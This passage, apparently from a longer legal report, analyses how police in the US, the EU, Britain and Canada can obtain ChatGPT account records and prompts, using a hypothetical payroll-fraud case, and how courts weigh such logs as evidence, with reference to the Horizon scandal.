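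A provider is in a better position to get a ruling. If OpenAI asked a judge to cancel a broad reverse prompt warrant, the judge would have to decide whether the SCA covers ChatGPT and authorises the request, and whether the request was specific enough. An appeal would then produce a decision that binds other courts in the region. OpenAI could also appeal Corley's order, but it would have little to gain after the publication of the logs on 8 December.

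The California Supreme Court's decision in *Snap* could settle whether companies that use their customers' content fall outside the Act, but only for California's state courts, because federal courts interpret federal law for themselves. The court could also avoid that question by deciding only whether the trial judge had good reason to uphold Pina's subpoena, which it agreed to consider. In *Chatrie*, the lower courts may decide how precise a geofence warrant has to be, and that ruling would be the closest guide to reverse prompt warrants.

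Congress could settle the statutory question with a short amendment that adds AI services to the definition of a remote computing service (RCS) and removes the condition about a company's other purposes. It could also limit reverse warrants, for example by capping the number of accounts a provider may name. But if the courts hold that searching everybody's chats for a prompt violates the Fourth Amendment, Congress cannot authorise such searches.

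## Police access outside the United States and across borders

Suppose Dana, Marco and the lodger live in Leipzig, Germany, and the payroll email reached a hospital there. The Leipzig police have the email and suspect someone used ChatGPT to write it, but OpenAI's records are in California. The police can ask OpenAI for help, go through the US government, or, since August 2026, send a binding order to the company's European office.

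### A voluntary request or a treaty request

Asking OpenAI is the quickest option. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) lets a provider give non-content records to foreign police, so OpenAI could send the Leipzig police a name, an email address and IP addresses if it chose to and European data protection law allowed it. If the SCA covers ChatGPT, OpenAI generally couldn't send them the prompts.

To get those, German police have traditionally needed mutual legal assistance, in which one government gathers evidence for another under a treaty. The request goes from the Leipzig prosecutor through Germany's Federal Office of Justice to the US Department of Justice, and an American prosecutor then asks a federal judge for a warrant. The judge has to find probable cause, so US authorities may ask for more facts even when the request would satisfy a German court.

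In 2013 a White House review group estimated that the US took about ten months on average to fulfill mutual legal assistance requests. US authorities can have OpenAI preserve the records in the meantime, but the Stored Communications Act allows only two 90-day periods, which end about four months before the average request is fulfilled. The IP address may become useless even sooner, because German internet companies have typically kept records of which subscriber had which address for about a week. Germany's justice ministry proposed a three-month minimum in December 2025.

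### Whether the EU's orders cover chatbots

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), usually called the e-Evidence Regulation, has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets judges and prosecutors in one member state demand records directly from a company's office or legal representative in another, wherever the company stores them. OpenAI serves European users through a subsidiary in Ireland, and Ireland has opted into the Regulation.

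The Regulation does not mention chatbots. It covers services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or otherwise process data for users if "the storage of data is a defining component". Its preamble gives cloud hosting and gaming platforms as examples, and excludes online legal and accounting services.

The Regulation might cover Dana's free ChatGPT account but not the small company's app for drafting emails. OpenAI could argue that Dana wants answers, not storage, but this is weak because ChatGPT saves her conversations until she deletes them and lets her return to them months later. The argument is stronger for an API customer whose prompts OpenAI keeps for 30 days only for its own safety checks. OpenAI could also argue that Dana communicates only with the company, but so do customers of a cloud storage company, and the Regulation plainly covers them.

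The law firm Orrick's guide *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) lists AI chatbots among the covered services, but calls the definition unclear and says services have to be classified case by case. If OpenAI challenged an order, a national court could ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the rules cover its service, and the answer would bind every participating member state.

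### Deadlines and safeguards

A prosecutor can approve an order for Dana's name, email address and payment details in any criminal case. The same rule covers IP addresses, port numbers and times if police want them only to identify the user.

An order for the prompts needs a judge. The crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions for some computer, child abuse and terrorism offences. Fraud carries up to five years in Germany, so the payroll case would qualify. The order must also be proportionate and one that a German court could have issued in a purely domestic case.

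OpenAI would have ten days to comply with an order, or eight hours if someone's life or safety were in imminent danger. Police can also have it preserve records for 60 days, and then for another 30. According to Orrick, fines can reach 2% of a company's worldwide turnover. The EU doesn't require companies to keep records in case police want them later, so police can't obtain a chat if the order arrives after OpenAI has erased it.

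Negotiators argued most about whether the company's host country should review these orders, according to *The Use of Electronic Evidence*. They settled on a limited check. A German judge who orders the prompts must notify the Irish authorities, who can refuse the order on grounds such as press freedom. But the judge does not have to notify them if there are reasonable grounds to believe the crime took place in Germany and the user lives there. Both conditions are met in Dana's case, so the German judge would be the main safeguard. Dana could challenge the order in a German court.

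The rules may work unevenly at first because each country enforces them through its own authorities. Agence Europe's *Implementing e-evidence package* reported that, before the Regulation took effect, Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, had found problems with notifications, deadlines and differing national models.

A suspect's lawyer can also ask for an order where national law gives the defence that right. Dana's lawyer, for example, could ask a German court to seek Marco's chats, which an American lawyer may be unable to subpoena.

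### Finding an account from the text of an email

The Leipzig police don't know which account produced the email. The Regulation lets them leave the user's name out of an order whose sole purpose is to identify the user, so they could try sending OpenAI the text and asking whose account it came from.

It is unclear which safeguards would apply. The police would receive only a name and an email address, and a prosecutor can approve a request for those details for any crime. But OpenAI would have to search the text of other people's conversations to find them. A court could treat the request as one for content and require a judge's approval. That reading seems better, because the stricter rules exist to protect what people write.

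OpenAI might also object that US law forbids it from giving the prompts to foreign police. According to Orrick, a court in the country that issued the order would then review the conflict and could uphold, change or withdraw the order. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the SCA covers ChatGPT, which would make this objection harder to win.

### The CLOUD Act and Britain's agreement

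Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 partly to reduce such conflicts. One part requires providers under US jurisdiction to give US police the records they control, even those stored abroad. The other part lets the US government make agreements with countries whose legal safeguards it accepts. Police in those countries can then send orders directly to US companies, and the SCA no longer prevents the companies from complying.

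The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022. A British judge can order a US company to produce stored chats, normally within seven days. The crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the order may not target US citizens or anyone in the United States. If Dana had sent the payroll email to a hospital in Leeds from Boston, the police in Leeds would still need mutual legal assistance to get the chats.

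An order must also name a person, account, device or other "specific identifier". A long, distinctive ChatGPT reply might count as one, though a common question surely wouldn't. The United States also has an agreement with Australia. It began negotiating one with the EU in 2019, but the Leipzig police can't use this route unless those talks succeed.

The CLOUD Act's duty to produce records stored abroad applies only to the two kinds of provider that the SCA covers. Pervaiz argues that the SCA's definitions of those providers also shape international treaties on cybercrime, including the Budapest Convention and the newer UN convention. If ChatGPT falls outside the SCA, US police could not use the CLOUD Act to compel OpenAI to produce records stored abroad, but OpenAI could give prompts to foreign police without breaking the SCA.

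### Canada's protection for IP addresses

Canada's Supreme Court has given more protection than US courts to records that connect online activity to a person. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), police in Saskatoon had traced child abuse images to an IP address and asked the internet company, without a court order, whose it was. The company named the suspect's sister, whose connection he used while living with her. The Court held that the request was a search, since it could link a person to online activity they expected to be anonymous. It still allowed the evidence, partly because the police reasonably believed they were acting lawfully.

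In *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), Calgary police investigating fraudulent online purchases asked a payment company for the IP addresses used to make them. They then got a court order for the subscribers' names, as *Spencer* required. One address belonged to the suspect and the other to his father. The Court held, five to four, that asking for the addresses was itself a search.

These rulings make it harder for police to start tracing a conversation to a person, but they don't make the tracing more reliable. In *Spencer*, the internet company's record was accurate but listed the wrong member of the household.

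| Rule | United States (SCA) | EU e-Evidence Regulation | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address of an unknown user | Subpoena, usually without a judge | Prosecutor or judge | Court approval, except in emergencies |
| Prompts | Warrant | Judge; usually a crime with a maximum sentence of three years or more | Court order |
| Preservation | 90 days, renewable once; no judge | 60 days, plus 30; prosecutor or judge | 21 days on an officer's demand, 90 days with a court order |

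Under Canada's Criminal Code, an officer's preservation demand can last 90 days instead of 21 if the offence is under foreign law. To get the chats, police need a production order, which requires reasonable grounds to believe that somebody committed an offence and that the records will provide evidence of it. In 2018 British Columbia's appeal court held that a judge could issue one against Craigslist, a US company with no Canadian office, but whether such an order can be enforced abroad is a separate question.

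Canadian police might also receive an IP address that the FBI obtained by subpoena. Canada's Charter of Rights generally doesn't bind foreign police, so the protection in *Bykovets* could be easy to lose when the provider is American.

### Canadian proposals after Tumbler Ridge

The SCA may also limit what AI companies can tell Canadian police without being asked. Its emergency exception allows disclosure of content to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a US federal, state or local body. Read literally, the exception would let OpenAI report a planned shooting in British Columbia to the FBI but not directly to the RCMP.

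The Canadian government introduced its main response to the shooting, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), in June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when chatbot and social media companies "should notify" the RCMP, though that wording doesn't create a duty to do so. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This test doesn't mention imminence, so it looks easier to meet than the rule OpenAI applied to the attacker's account in 2025.

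British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the bill did not require AI companies to report violent content to police, Fraser Valley Today reported. In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said that month that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year.

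A legal duty to report might not change much. The law professor Emily Laidlaw told the Lethbridge Herald (2026) that a statutory threshold would probably resemble the one OpenAI already had. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that police already knew the attacker well and had once seized guns from her home, while OpenAI knew only what she had typed. A report could still have helped if it had let police connect the chats to her. The most useful part of the guidelines may therefore be their list of what information a company should provide.

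Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor chats and disclose them to police. The bill states that nothing in it requires companies to search proactively for harmful content. But it would require a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill someone and direct that user to a crisis service. A chatbot can't do this unless software checks what users write.

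The bill would also make social media companies keep violent content and related data for a year after they remove the content. The version introduced in June has no equivalent section for chatbots, although eight months passed between OpenAI's ban and the shooting. The committee could add one with a short amendment.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

When prosecutors in England and Wales use a log as evidence, courts presume that the computer that produced it was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A 1984 statute required prosecutors to prove that the computer was working properly, but Parliament repealed that rule in 1999 after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it impractical.

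The presumption contributed to one of Britain's worst miscarriages of justice. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran Post Office branches, largely because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed the software and repeatedly asked for records of its faults. She went to prison in 2010 without getting the records she needed. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, its supplier, could change branch accounts remotely without the people running the branches knowing. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

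Defendants needed evidence of a fault to displace the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. Dana would be in a similar position if OpenAI's software had attached somebody else's conversation to her account. The presumption shouldn't help a prosecutor prove that she typed the request, since a computer can work perfectly while Marco uses it. But Horizon shows how easily a court can treat an entry under someone's account as that person's act.

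In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It distinguished evidence that software generates from material that a device merely records, such as text messages between people. The call closed that April with the presumption still in place. A chat log would contain both kinds of evidence, because OpenAI's system records Dana's prompts but generates the replies and the safety flags. If Parliament replaces the presumption only for generated evidence, prosecutors might have to show that a fraud flag is reliable but not that the system logged the prompts under the right account. It would be safer to apply the new rule to the whole log.

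### One log in two courts

Suppose hospitals in Leipzig and Boston both received the payroll email, and prosecutors in both countries want to use OpenAI's log as evidence. In Boston, the prosecutor has to authenticate the log before jurors see it. German courts have no separate authentication stage. The judges weigh all the evidence freely and explain their verdict in writing. A valid order under the e-Evidence Regulation guarantees delivery of the log, but national courts decide how to assess it.

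A German court may still have to exclude the evidence. French police hacked the encrypted phone network EncroChat in 2020 and shared the messages with Germany, but kept their method secret. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a court must disregard such evidence if the defendant can't comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the verdict. If OpenAI found Dana's account by searching for the email's text and refused to explain how the search worked, her lawyer could argue that she can't comment effectively on the result.

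Investigators who expect a case to cross borders would do well to meet the strictest rules from the start. They would ask a judge to approve the request for the IP address, even where a subpoena is enough, and get the port number too. They would also ask OpenAI for the full text the model received, a signed account of how its system records and searches conversations, and a list of known faults. If they wait until a second country asks, OpenAI may already have deleted the text.
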